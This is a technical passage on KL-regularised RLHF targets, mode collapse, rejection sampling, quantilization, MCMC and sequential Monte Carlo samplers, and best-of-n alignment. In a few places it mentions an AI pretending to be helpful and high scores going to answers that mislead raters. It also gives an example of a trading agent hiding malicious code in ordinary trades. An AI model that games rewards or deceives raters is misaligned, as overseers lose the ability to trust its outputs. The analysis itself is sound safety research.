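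Korbak and colleagues have a partial answer for tasks such as translation, where people seem to want only the best output. A full distribution shows how uncertain the model is. Also, the single most likely output is often poor, and methods that compare many samples can improve on it. But a developer could get these practical benefits without believing that variety is good in itself.

A stronger reason to stay close to the reference model is that rewards are wrong. If we expect to score truthfulness accurately one day, the penalty is a temporary fix. But if we expect scores always to have exploitable errors, the reference model supplies information about sensible text that the reward lacks, and ignoring it would be a mistake even with unlimited computing power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good rewards will become. It is also partly about purpose, since someone who wants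 a model to predict the world rather than act in it has reason to want a conditioned version of the original predictor.

It can be hard to say what the reward has conditioned the model on. A reward of 1 for text that mentions a cat is easy to interpret, but a high score for helpfulness could come from a helpful author, an author who wants the rater's approval, or an AI that is pretending to be helpful. These authors might write the same text on the training prompts but different text on others. The formula for π* doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it determines the distribution for a prompt only once we know the reward there. Training covers only some prompts, and the network has to generalise to the rest.

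The result also depends on β, which sets the strength of the conditioning. If the reward is the log probability that a response has some property, β = 1 gives ordinary conditioning on that property. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.01 counts one uncertain judgement as 100 independent ones. Bounding the reward helps limit this effect. If all rewards lie within a range of width M, the tilt can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(M/β).

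### Whether the tilted distribution is diverse

π* gives some probability to everything the reference model can write, but that probability can be negligible. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings the target itself has only one mode, a single region of high-reward responses with substantial probability. In that case, even an algorithm that reached the target exactly would produce a model without diversity.

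Their argument rests on the ratio of two probabilities under π*. In one of their examples there are two good kinds of answer. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the reference model. The other has a reward of 1 and a log probability of about −5.95, so it is better but about seven times rarer. Under π*, the log odds of the better answer against the more common one are

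−1.90 + 0.25/β

The two answers are equally likely under π* when β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The table below gives the better answer's share of the pair's total probability under π*.

| β | Share of the better, rarer answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 44% |
| 0.132 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99999% |

The more common answer's share falls below 10% once β is less than about 0.061. If the reward gap were 0.025 instead of 0.25, β would have to be below 0.0061 for that to happen. Whether a mode survives therefore depends on the reward gap divided by β and on how common each mode was to begin with. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. Reward models are not nearly accurate enough for a gap of 0.1 to justify such a large change. Raising β protects the mode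 with lower reward but also leaves more probability on bad answers.

When two answers have equal rewards, β has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities, which is why C stayed three times as likely as D when both were right. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, because a rare solution never becomes more likely relative to a common one. "Collapse" seems too strong a word, because the target keeps whatever balance the reference model had among right answers. If that balance is too narrow, the narrowness comes from the reference model.

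Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the target. It picks an anchor z, the sampled response with the highest reference probability among those whose reward reaches a chosen threshold. Each response y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β log[π0(z)/π0(y)]

Exponentiating cancels the reference probability of y, so all these responses are equally likely under the new target. In the version of the four-response example where C and D are right and earn a reward of 1, with β = 0.01, the anchor is C and the reward for D rises from 1 to 1.011. This small increase raises D's probability under the target from 25% to 50%.

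GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters. On a reward model not used in training, MARA scored 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the penalty reversed, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It also did better on two of three measures of diversity. In a drug design task, it usually found slightly more high-scoring molecules for the same number of evaluations, with about the same structural variety. A possible drawback is that giving equal probability to all responses that reach the threshold discards the reference model's preferences among them, including any preference for fluent ones. When a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a garbled solution with the right answer gets the same reward as a clear one.

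*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different change, dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. Updates balance when the scaled rewards are all equal, so each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its original reward, however common the outcome was at the start. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and serves only to keep the policy near the reference model.

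### When training misses a diverse target

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments shows a collapse that their formula doesn't predict. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all runs but one ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which had the higher probability under the reference model. Under π*, the two numbers would have kept their original ratio, and no run would have settled on 2, so the training process must have caused at least part of this collapse. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

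Training could miss the optimum here. In the four-response example where C and D are correct, the only optimum is the 3-to-1 mixture of C and D, and always returning C is 0.29 nats further from the reference model than that mixture. At β = 0.001, this difference changes the objective by 0.0003, about as much as one extra wrong answer in 3,500. The pull back toward the mixture is therefore very weak compared with the noise from sampling a few responses at a time.

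*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses a model small enough for exact calculation to demonstrate the collapse it predicts when a network can't represent the target. The model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its last token matches its first. The reference model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses the last token by looking only at the middle one, so it can't represent a varied distribution of valid sequences. It can still produce a valid sequence every time by repeating one token.

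At β = 0.2, π* would produce valid sequences almost 99% of the time and spread its probability over all nine of them. The trained policy instead put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Minimising the forward KL to the reference model's valid outputs, without RL, gave a policy with the same handicap much more variety, but only 39% of its sequences were valid, so nearly all the improvement in validity was lost. The paper also reports that the collapse at small β occurred even when the policy had no handicap and could represent the target exactly, because steep early gains in validity drew the optimiser away from the target.

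Researchers disagree about how much the form of the divergence matters. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call the divergence a neglected key to the loss of diversity and criticise the focus on the standard KL penalty. Both views can be partly right. Replacing KL(π‖π0) with KL(π0‖π) doesn't change the optimal ratio between equally rewarded answers, so it does little for diversity at the optimum. But KL(π0‖π) grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response falls to zero, so it can stop training from eliminating an answer.

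Many training programs don't optimise the objective that their developers write down. GRPO's usual loss, for example, has a different optimum, so diversity collapse in a model trained with it isn't direct evidence about π*. The difference also affects accuracy. At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that using the correct gradient instead of GRPO's arrangement improved one model's scores by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, and the other model's by 16% and 4%. Adding a KL estimate to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient.

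The gap widens when the samples come from an older version of the policy, as in large training systems that generate responses and update the policy at the same time. An exact correction has to weight each response by how much more likely it has become since it was sampled. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight for the whole response is about 21,000. Such large weights make the updates extremely noisy, and training code usually approximates or omits them. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses which weights each form of the penalty needs. In Shah and colleagues' tests with old samples, no arrangement had a correct gradient, but two of them kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty, so the penalty can evidently be useful even when it doesn't lead to π*.

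### Exploration

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object to a popular "RL as inference" approximation because it neglects exploration. An agent that doesn't know how its environment works has to consider what it will learn from each action as well as the reward it will get. They show that the approximation can do badly even on very basic problems.

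For example, suppose one action always gives a reward of 1. A second, untried action has a 25% chance of always giving 3 and a 75% chance of always giving 0. Its average reward is 0.75, so it looks worse. Over 100 rounds, always choosing the first action gives a total reward of 100. Trying the second action once, then keeping whichever is better, gives 149 on average. A policy that starts with even odds and tilts them by average reward at β = 0.05 would choose the second action less than 1% of the time.

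O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the inference approach, with a small modification, gives algorithms that provably perform well. The modified method is equivalent to K-learning, which they connect to Thompson sampling, where an agent draws one plausible hypothesis about its environment and acts as if it were true.

The objection is weaker for the standard RLHF objective. Training code can use the reward model to score any response, and a response has no effect on later prompts, so the formula for π* doesn't omit any uncertainty that the agent could resolve. The objection matters more for reaching π*, since the formula doesn't provide a way to find good responses that the policy rarely samples. It applies fully when developers collect new human comparisons during training, because the responses they show to judges determine what the next reward model learns.

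### Training without a penalty

According to *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, developers now mostly use a small fixed β instead of adjusting it during training as Ziegler and colleagues did, and many recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that some researchers consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Shah and colleagues' results are consistent with that view, since lower values of β gave higher accuracy in their two stable arrangements.

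At β = 0, the objective no longer mentions the reference model, so the inference reading, taken literally, has no target left. But training still starts from the reference model and moves in small steps. Suppose that each update exactly maximises the expected reward minus η times the divergence from the current policy, instead of from the reference model. By the same derivation as for π*, each update multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/η) and rescales them. After k updates,

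π_k(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(k r(y)/η)

This is the tilted distribution with β = η/k. With η = 10, the policy in the four-response example reaches the β = 1 distribution after 10 updates and the β = 0.1 distribution after 100. Stopping early can therefore have the same effect as a penalty, at least in this idealised case. Penalised training gives the same result if developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Shah and colleagues mention this replacement as a way to close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

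PPO's limit on the size of each update only roughly approximates this procedure, and it controls how fast the policy moves, not how far it ends up from the reference model. Real updates also contain errors, which nothing corrects without a penalty. If sampling noise halves the share of one right answer, later updates don't tend to restore it, because all right answers earn the same reward. The inference reading still gives a testable prediction for models trained without a penalty. If training has followed the idealised path, right answers to a given problem should occur in the same proportions as in the reference model.

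## Rejection sampling and other ways to draw from the same target

Rejection sampling draws from π* exactly, without training the network or computing Z. It needs samples from the reference model, a reward for each one, and r_max, the highest reward that any response can get. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a response y from π0.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).
3. If it fails, discard it and go back to step 1.

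In the four-response example at β = 1, the acceptance probabilities are 0.050 for A, 0.135 for B, 0.368 for C and 1 for D.

To see why this works, recall that π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) = Z π*(y). The probability that a single draw produces y and passes the test is therefore

π0(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) = π*(y) × Z exp(−r_max/β)

The factor after π*(y) is the same for every response, so accepted responses occur in exactly the proportions of π*. Summing over all responses gives the probability that a draw passes, Z exp(−r_max/β). The expected number of draws per accepted response is one divided by that:

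M = exp(r_max/β)/Z

In the example, about 17% of draws pass, so one answer takes 5.9 draws on average. Four draws are enough about half the time, but 2.4% of answers need more than 20.

### What a draw costs

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) gives the expected number of rejections as exp(r_max/β), without dividing by Z. This can't be right in general, because adding 10 to every reward would multiply the formula's value by exp(10/β) without changing any acceptance probability. The formula gives the correct expected number of draws if the rewards are first shifted so that Z = 1.

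M is also the largest value of the density ratio π*(y)/π0(y), which equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The ratio is highest for the top-scoring response. In the example that response is D, which is 5.9 times as likely under π* as under π0. The divergence KL(π*‖π0) is the average of the log ratio under π*, so it can't exceed log M, but it can be much smaller. In the example it is 0.53 nats, while log M is 1.77. Rejection sampling can therefore need many draws per accepted response even when the target is close to the reference model on average, because the number of draws depends on the largest ratio.

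The table below shows how M grows as β falls, in the example and in a more realistic case where rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at 5 above the mean.

| β | M, four responses | M, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 3,000 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 190,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.5 million |

The expected number of draws per accepted response levels off at 20 in the example because the best response makes up a twentieth of the reference model's output. In a real language model, the highest-scoring response may be far rarer. If we know only that rewards lie between −1 and 1, M could be as high as exp(2/β), or about 485 million at β = 0.1. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, conclude from a bound of this kind that rejection sampling is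 computationally infeasible when β is low.

We can draw from any policy q, not just the reference model, as long as we can compute its probabilities and it can produce every response that π* can. We then accept each response y with probability proportional to π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/q(y). If q gives the four responses equal probability, an answer takes 1.3 draws on average instead of 5.9. We can therefore train a policy to be close to π* and then use rejection to remove the remaining error.

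### When the highest reward is unknown

A reward model's maximum is rarely known, so in practice someone has to guess r_max. A guess that is too high keeps the samples exact but wastes draws. Using 4 instead of 3 in the example multiplies the number of draws needed by 2.7, to about 16.

If the guess is too low, the formula gives some acceptance probabilities above 1, which the sampler has to treat as 1. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) analyse this procedure as quasi-rejection sampling in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*. For a guess c, the accepted responses follow the tilted distribution for the reward min(r(y), c), so any response that scores above c is treated as if it scored exactly c.

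With a guess of 2 in the example, C and D both pass every time. The average number of draws falls to 2.6, but D's share of the answers falls from 29% to 13%. Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from π* is at most the probability under π* of scoring above the guess. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of responses. In the example, the limit is 0.29 and the actual distance is 0.16.

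Accepting a small error can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. In the bell-curve case at β = 0.5, only 5% of the target's responses score more than about 3.6 above the mean. Capping the reward there reduces the number of draws from 3,000 to about 200. A cap also makes sampling possible when no finite r_max exists. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) studies how many draws approximate sampling takes in general when the density ratio may have no upper limit but a divergence such as KL is finite. Eikema and colleagues demonstrate the approach on two Poisson distributions, with means of 10 and 11, whose ratio has no upper limit. Their sampler brought the total variation distance below 0.0001 while accepting a quarter of its draws.

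They also tested it on text, using the small version of GPT-2 to generate passages that contain the word "Wikileaks". They drew from the plain model, the model with prompts such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:", and a model fine-tuned towards the target. They could get as close to the target as they liked by accepting fewer draws. The same draws also provide estimates of Z, the acceptance rate and the error, which is an advantage over most approximate samplers. But the estimates can leave out responses that don't appear in the draws. In the four-response example, a batch without D gives the same estimates as it would if D didn't exist.

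Changing the penalty can also limit the number of draws. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the general form of the optimum when another divergence replaces KL. For a version of the chi-squared divergence, which penalises the squared density ratio instead of its logarithm, the optimal ratio is 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β, or zero where that is negative, with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio therefore rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. If the rewards span a range of 2 and β = 0.1, rejection sampling needs at most 21 draws on average per accepted sample, compared with the 485 million above. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses rejection sampling to draw from a target of this kind, chosen to protect against errors in the reward.

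### Hard filters

The simplest acceptance rule accepts every response that meets some condition and rejects the rest. If the reference model meets the condition with probability p, getting an accepted response takes 1/p draws on average. Each accepted response becomes 1/p times as likely as under the reference model, so the log ratio is the same for all of them and the KL divergence from the reference model is exactly log(1/p). In the example, accepting only D takes 20 draws on average and gives a divergence of 3.0 nats.

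Excluding a rare fault therefore takes far fewer draws, and adds far less KL divergence, than requiring a rare virtue. If 1% of responses contain a swear word, excluding them takes an average of 1.01 draws per accepted response and moves the distribution 0.01 nats from the original. Requiring a property that 1% of responses have takes 100 draws and moves it 4.6 nats. For independent conditions, the draws multiply and the nats add, so requiring three conditions that each hold 10% of the time takes 1,000 draws and moves the distribution 6.9 nats.

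Filtering suits yes-or-no requirements, such as code having to pass its tests. When the reward is a matter of degree, a filter needs a cutoff, and it keeps responses just above the cutoff while discarding those just below, even though their rewards are almost the same.

### Quantilization

Quantilization sets the cutoff so that a chosen fraction of the reference distribution scores above it. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With a language model as the trusted distribution, we can estimate the cutoff by scoring a batch of samples, then discard samples that score below it. Each answer takes about 1/q draws.

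The method comes with a guarantee against harms that the reward leaves out. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. A quantilizer makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(y) c(y)

Picking from the top 10% can therefore be at most 10 times as harmful, on average, as sampling from the reference model, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor also shows that quantilization is optimal under this constraint. If the bound has to hold for every possible harm, it has to hold when only one response is harmful, so no response can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model. Quantilization gets the most expected reward under that cap by giving each response as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the best, until the total reaches 1.

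By the same argument, π* is at most M times as harmful as the reference model, so M limits harm as well as setting the average number of draws rejection sampling needs per accepted sample. In the example at β = 1, a quantilizer with the same bound of 5.9 would return D 29% of the time and C 71% of the time. Its expected reward is higher than that of π* (2.29 against 1.76), but it is also further from the reference model (1.61 nats against 0.53). Quantilization gives the highest expected reward for a given limit on the largest ratio, while π* gives the highest for a given limit on the average log ratio. The better choice depends on whether we worry more about a rare disaster or about a general drift away from sensible text.

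A related argument for conditioning on a high but ordinary score, rather than maximising, is that the highest scores may go mostly to misleading answers. Suppose raters mark answers out of 10, and 5% of the reference model's answers deserve an 8 while 0.1% get an 8 by misleading the rater. If we condition on a score of 8, about 2% of the answers are misleading. But if one answer in 100,000 deserves a 10 and one in 10,000 gets a 10 by misleading the rater, then 91% of the answers are misleading when we condition on a 10. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but selecting as hard as possible might leave only bad apples.

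An agent that settles for "good enough" might still build a maximiser, since that would be good enough too. A quantilizer is partly protected against this, because its probability of building one is at most 1/q times the probability under the reference distribution.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the reference distribution. If the reference model does something disastrous once in a million responses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000, but one with q = 0.000001 could do so every time. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and a language model trained on internet text is not obviously trustworthy. Quantilization also doesn't help when the only way to score highly is to cheat, because then the whole top fraction is bad. MIRI mentions another weak case, in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Harms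 and benefits may cancel out under the reference distribution, but the guarantee only limits how much the harms grow and doesn't ensure that the benefits grow as much.

Filtering a response sentence by sentence gives a far weaker guarantee than filtering it as a whole, because ten decisions that each come from the top 10% can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The assumption can fail badly. For example, a trading program that only buys or sells one share at a time could spell out malicious code in the pattern of a million ordinary trades.

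### Metropolis-Hastings

When M is in the millions, rejection sampling wastes nearly all its work, because every failure sends it back to an empty page. Metropolis-Hastings keeps a current response and tries to replace it. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, apply this to language models in a method called QAlign. It starts with one sample y from the reference model and repeats the following steps:

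1. Pick a random position in y.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the reference model write a new ending, which gives y′.
3. Move to y′ with probability min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × |y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Otherwise stay at y.

If the length stays the same, a new response with a higher reward is always accepted, and one whose reward is lower by 1 is accepted 37% of the time at β = 1. The length ratio corrects for any given position being more likely to be chosen in a shorter response. The rule needs neither Z nor r_max, because it uses only the difference between two rewards. It also doesn't need the reference model's probabilities, so the method can work with a closed model if its interface can continue a partial response.

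We can see why the chain of responses settles at π* in the simple case where every step rewrites the whole response. If the current response follows π*, the probability of being at a and moving to b is

π*(a) π0(b) min{1, exp((r(b) − r(a))/β)} = π0(a) π0(b) min{exp(r(a)/β), exp(r(b)/β)}/Z

The right-hand side doesn't change when a and b swap places, so moves from a to b are exactly as common as moves from b to a, and the distribution stays at π*.

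The chain takes time to reach the target distribution. In the example, D's probability rises from 5% to 20% after 5 steps, 26% after 10 and 29% after 20. The remaining error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per step, so this version of the chain is slow whenever rejection sampling needs many samples. The chain can only be faster if it keeps good beginnings, but then successive responses share text. In a 200-token response, only one step in 20 on average tries to change anything in the first ten tokens, so if the whole approach to a problem is wrong, the chain can spend a long time revising only the ending. A low β makes this worse because the chain can hardly ever pass through a worse response on its way to a better one. At β = 0.1, the chance of accepting a drop of 1 in reward is about 1 in 22,000.

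Faria and Smith avoided this by tuning β until the chain accepted about half its proposals. This keeps the chain moving, but it means they chose the target partly because it was easy to reach. They then took the most common answer among the responses in the chain or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others. The table gives accuracy in percent with 1,024 responses per question. The first four rows use an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training, and the last uses the same model after DPO.

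| Method | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU-Redux | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAlign | 75.4 | 51.5 | 87.8 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 67.1 |
| Weighted vote | 49.5 | 46.1 | 85.2 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Majority vote | 72.6 | 43.7 | 86.3 | 59.4 | 49.4 | 62.3 |
| Best-of-n | 59.3 | 45.3 | 74.3 | 57.1 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| DPO, majority vote | 76.2 | 45.4 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 55.8 | 65.6 |

QAlign beats every other method that uses the untrained model. Its lead over DPO is less convincing, because DPO is slightly ahead on three of the five tests and most of the difference in the average comes from TruthfulQA. The comparison with best-of-n also partly reflects the difference between voting and picking a single answer.

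The weighted vote is the more informative comparison. It draws independent responses from the reference model and weights each one's vote by exp(r/β), which is importance sampling from π*. With unlimited samples and the same β, the weighted vote and QAlign would choose the same answers. They differ by 8 points on average, so at least one of them is still far from its limit after 1,024 responses. The weighted vote probably is, since a few high-scoring responses can outweigh all the others, and on IFEval it does far worse than a vote that ignores the reward.

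None of this measures how close QAlign gets to π*. Eikema and colleagues warn that Metropolis-Hastings has no concrete test of convergence, so a chain can appear to have converged when it has missed important parts of the space. In their experiments, chains that made local edits produced much worse text than samplers that proposed whole passages with similar compute.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

We can also save work by testing a response before it is finished. Suppose again that A and C begin with "Yes" and B and D begin with "No", with one more word to follow, and that we know the average of exp(r) after each beginning, 2.47 for "Yes" and 5.20 for "No". We can then apply rejection sampling to each word. We always accept "No", and we accept "Yes" with probability 2.47/5.20, or 48%. We then accept or reject the second word in the same way. This gives exact samples from π* and generates about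 5.0 words per answer. Rejecting whole responses requires 11.7 words per answer, because each rejection discards two words.

Nobody knows these averages for a real model. Madhow and colleagues estimate them from samples, and also learn a cap for each step that the estimate should rarely exceed, so that the acceptance rate stays reasonable. In a two-dimensional toy problem, their method matched the results of rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer queries to the model, and those of best-of-n with 7 times fewer. On a diffusion language model, the saving over best-of-n was 20 to 40% for a fixed prompt. However, errors in the learned averages carry over into the samples, and better caps don't remove them.

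Sequential Monte Carlo can correct such errors at the end. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a learned "twist" function, ψ, to estimate the average of exp(r/β) over the ways a partial response might continue. The algorithm grows K responses side by side:

1. Extend each partial response by one token from the reference model.
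2. Give each one a weight equal to its new value of ψ divided by its previous value.
3. Draw K partial responses from this set, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. At the last token, use the true exp(r/β) in place of the new ψ, and return one response in proportion to the final weights.

With 20 partial responses in the example, we would expect 13 to begin with "Yes" and 7 with "No". The two groups have total weights of 32 and 36, so after the third step about 47% begin with "Yes", as they should under π*.

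Since the last step uses the true reward, the output approaches π* as K grows even if ψ is wrong, as long as ψ doesn't rule out any response that π* can produce. A poor ψ only requires a larger K, so developers can choose ψ for convenience. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests designing it by hand, for example by favouring partial sentences that contain words typical of the grammatical construction a learner is practising. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats reward models for unfinished reasoning as approximations to the ideal ψ, and *Sampling for Quality* (2026) avoids training an extra network.

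For a fixed K, if ψ undervalues the right opening, every copy of that opening may disappear in the first few steps, and later steps can't restore it. The K finished responses may also descend from one or two early survivors, in which case they amount to far fewer than K independent samples.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a rare event, in which a 33-million-parameter story model writes a story that a classifier rates as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of draws to produce one such story, which corresponds to a divergence of roughly 12 to 14 nats. Importance sampling from the reference model generally produced none. Sequential Monte Carlo with a learned ψ got close to the target but needed a large K. Using ψ to guide the choice of each token as well reduced the K needed by orders of magnitude.

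They also measured how far several methods were from their targets, which is usually impossible because Z is unknown. The average weights in sequential Monte Carlo give a lower bound on log Z, and running the algorithm with one exact sample from the target among the K gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are close, log Z is approximately known, and so is the divergence of any model whose probabilities we can compute. The table gives reverse KL followed by forward KL, in nats, for a single sample from each method. The ψ-guided sampler used Zhao and colleagues' own training method for ψ, and the "forward KL" row shows results for a network trained to minimise forward KL.

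| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text before a given ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ-guided sampling | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.9, 8.9 |
| Forward KL training | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.3, 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.4, 14.1 |

PPO came closest to the toxic-story target in reverse KL, the divergence it minimises, but was furthest from it in forward KL, as we would expect if it missed some of the target's variety. On reviews, the guided sampler was closest in both divergences. All three methods were far from the target on the third task. In these experiments, which used small models and simple rewards, neither training nor sampling was consistently closer to π*.

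The guided sampler also requires training, to fit ψ in advance. Each answer still takes K partial responses, unless ψ is good enough for one to suffice.

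## What distribution best-of-n samples from

Best-of-n samples from a distribution that is often close to π* but not identical to it. Because best-of-n selects a response using only the ranking of the responses, its distribution has a simple exact formula, which we can compare with π*.

### The probability of each response

Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference model scores at most r(y), and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly below r(y). The highest of n scores is at most r(y) only if all n draws score at most r(y), which has probability F(y)^n. In the same way, the highest score is strictly below r(y) with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that the highest score equals r(y). If no other response has the same reward, this is the probability that best-of-n returns y:

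π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Tied responses share this probability in proportion to their reference probabilities, as long as best-of-n chooses at random among tied draws.

In the four-response example, F is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.95 for C and 1 for D. Best-of-4 therefore returns A with probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.063, B with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.347, C with probability 0.405 and D with probability 0.185. Raising D's reward from 3 to 300 would not change these probabilities, but π* at β = 1 would then return D practically every time.

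The formula also limits how much likelier any response can become. For a response with reference probability p, F⁻ is F − p, and F^n − (F − p)^n is largest when F = 1. So

π_n(y)/π0(y) ≤ [1 − (1 − p)^n]/p ≤ n

The second step holds because the chance of drawing y at least once in n attempts is at most np. Best-of-n is therefore at most n times as harmful on average as the reference model, whatever the harm is, by the same argument as for quantilization. In the example, D is 3.7 times as likely under best-of-4 as under the reference model, and 5.9 times as likely under π* at β = 1.

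A quantilizer with the same limit of 4 samples from the top quarter of the reference distribution. Its expected reward is higher than that of best-of-4 (2.00 against 1.71), but it is also further from the reference model (1.03 nats against 0.57). It multiplies the probability of every response in the top quarter by 4, except those at the cutoff, whereas best-of-4 comes close to that factor only for the very best responses.

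### The KL divergence from the reference model

Suppose there are so many possible responses, each so unlikely, that we can treat the reward as continuous. Give each response a rank u = F(y), the fraction of reference draws that it beats. Under the reference model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, the highest of n ranks is at most u with probability u^n, so its density is n u^(n−1). This is also the density ratio between best-of-n and the reference model, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm:

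KL(π_n‖π0) = log n + (n − 1) E[log u]

For a single draw, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best of n draws has the smallest −log u, and the smallest of n such values has mean 1/n. So E[log u] = −1/n, and

KL(π_n‖π0) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. Even a policy that always returned the better output would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference model, so the true divergence can never exceed that. The formula, however, grows without limit:

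| n | Formula | True KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a short explanation based on the data processing inequality, under which merging outcomes can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. We can simulate a draw from the reference model by picking a random rank and looking up the response at that rank. If one response occupies a range of ranks, the lookup merges them, so the divergence between the distributions over responses can't exceed the divergence between the distributions over ranks.

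The error is small when repeated draws are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are the same. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. The error can be much larger for short answers. When they tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20. They also propose an estimate of the divergence that uses the reference probability of the returned response, and this estimate stayed close to the true value in their examples.

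Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence, and many used the formula to place best-of-n on these plots. The correction means that best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference model was never higher than plotted and was sometimes lower, so its tradeoff was at least as good as reported.

KL(π_n‖π0) is a poor measure of how much best-of-n suppresses low-ranked responses. Best-of-10 multiplies the probability of a response at the 10th percentile of reward by 10 × 0.1⁹, making it 100 million times rarer. If rewards are normally distributed, a tilted distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model makes that response only about 35 times rarer.

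### Win rate

Without ties, a best-of-n response beats one new draw from the reference model with probability n/(n + 1). The comparison involves n + 1 draws from the same model, each equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n made n of them. Its win rate is therefore 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1) in general, since ties can only reduce it. In the four-response example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 77.6%. With the two equally likely outputs, the win rate approaches 75% as n grows, because half of the reference model's draws are as good as anything best-of-n can return.

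This calculation compares responses using the same reward used to pick the best-of-n response. People's preferences differ from that reward, so the best-of-64 answers in *WebGPT* won only 68% of human comparisons.

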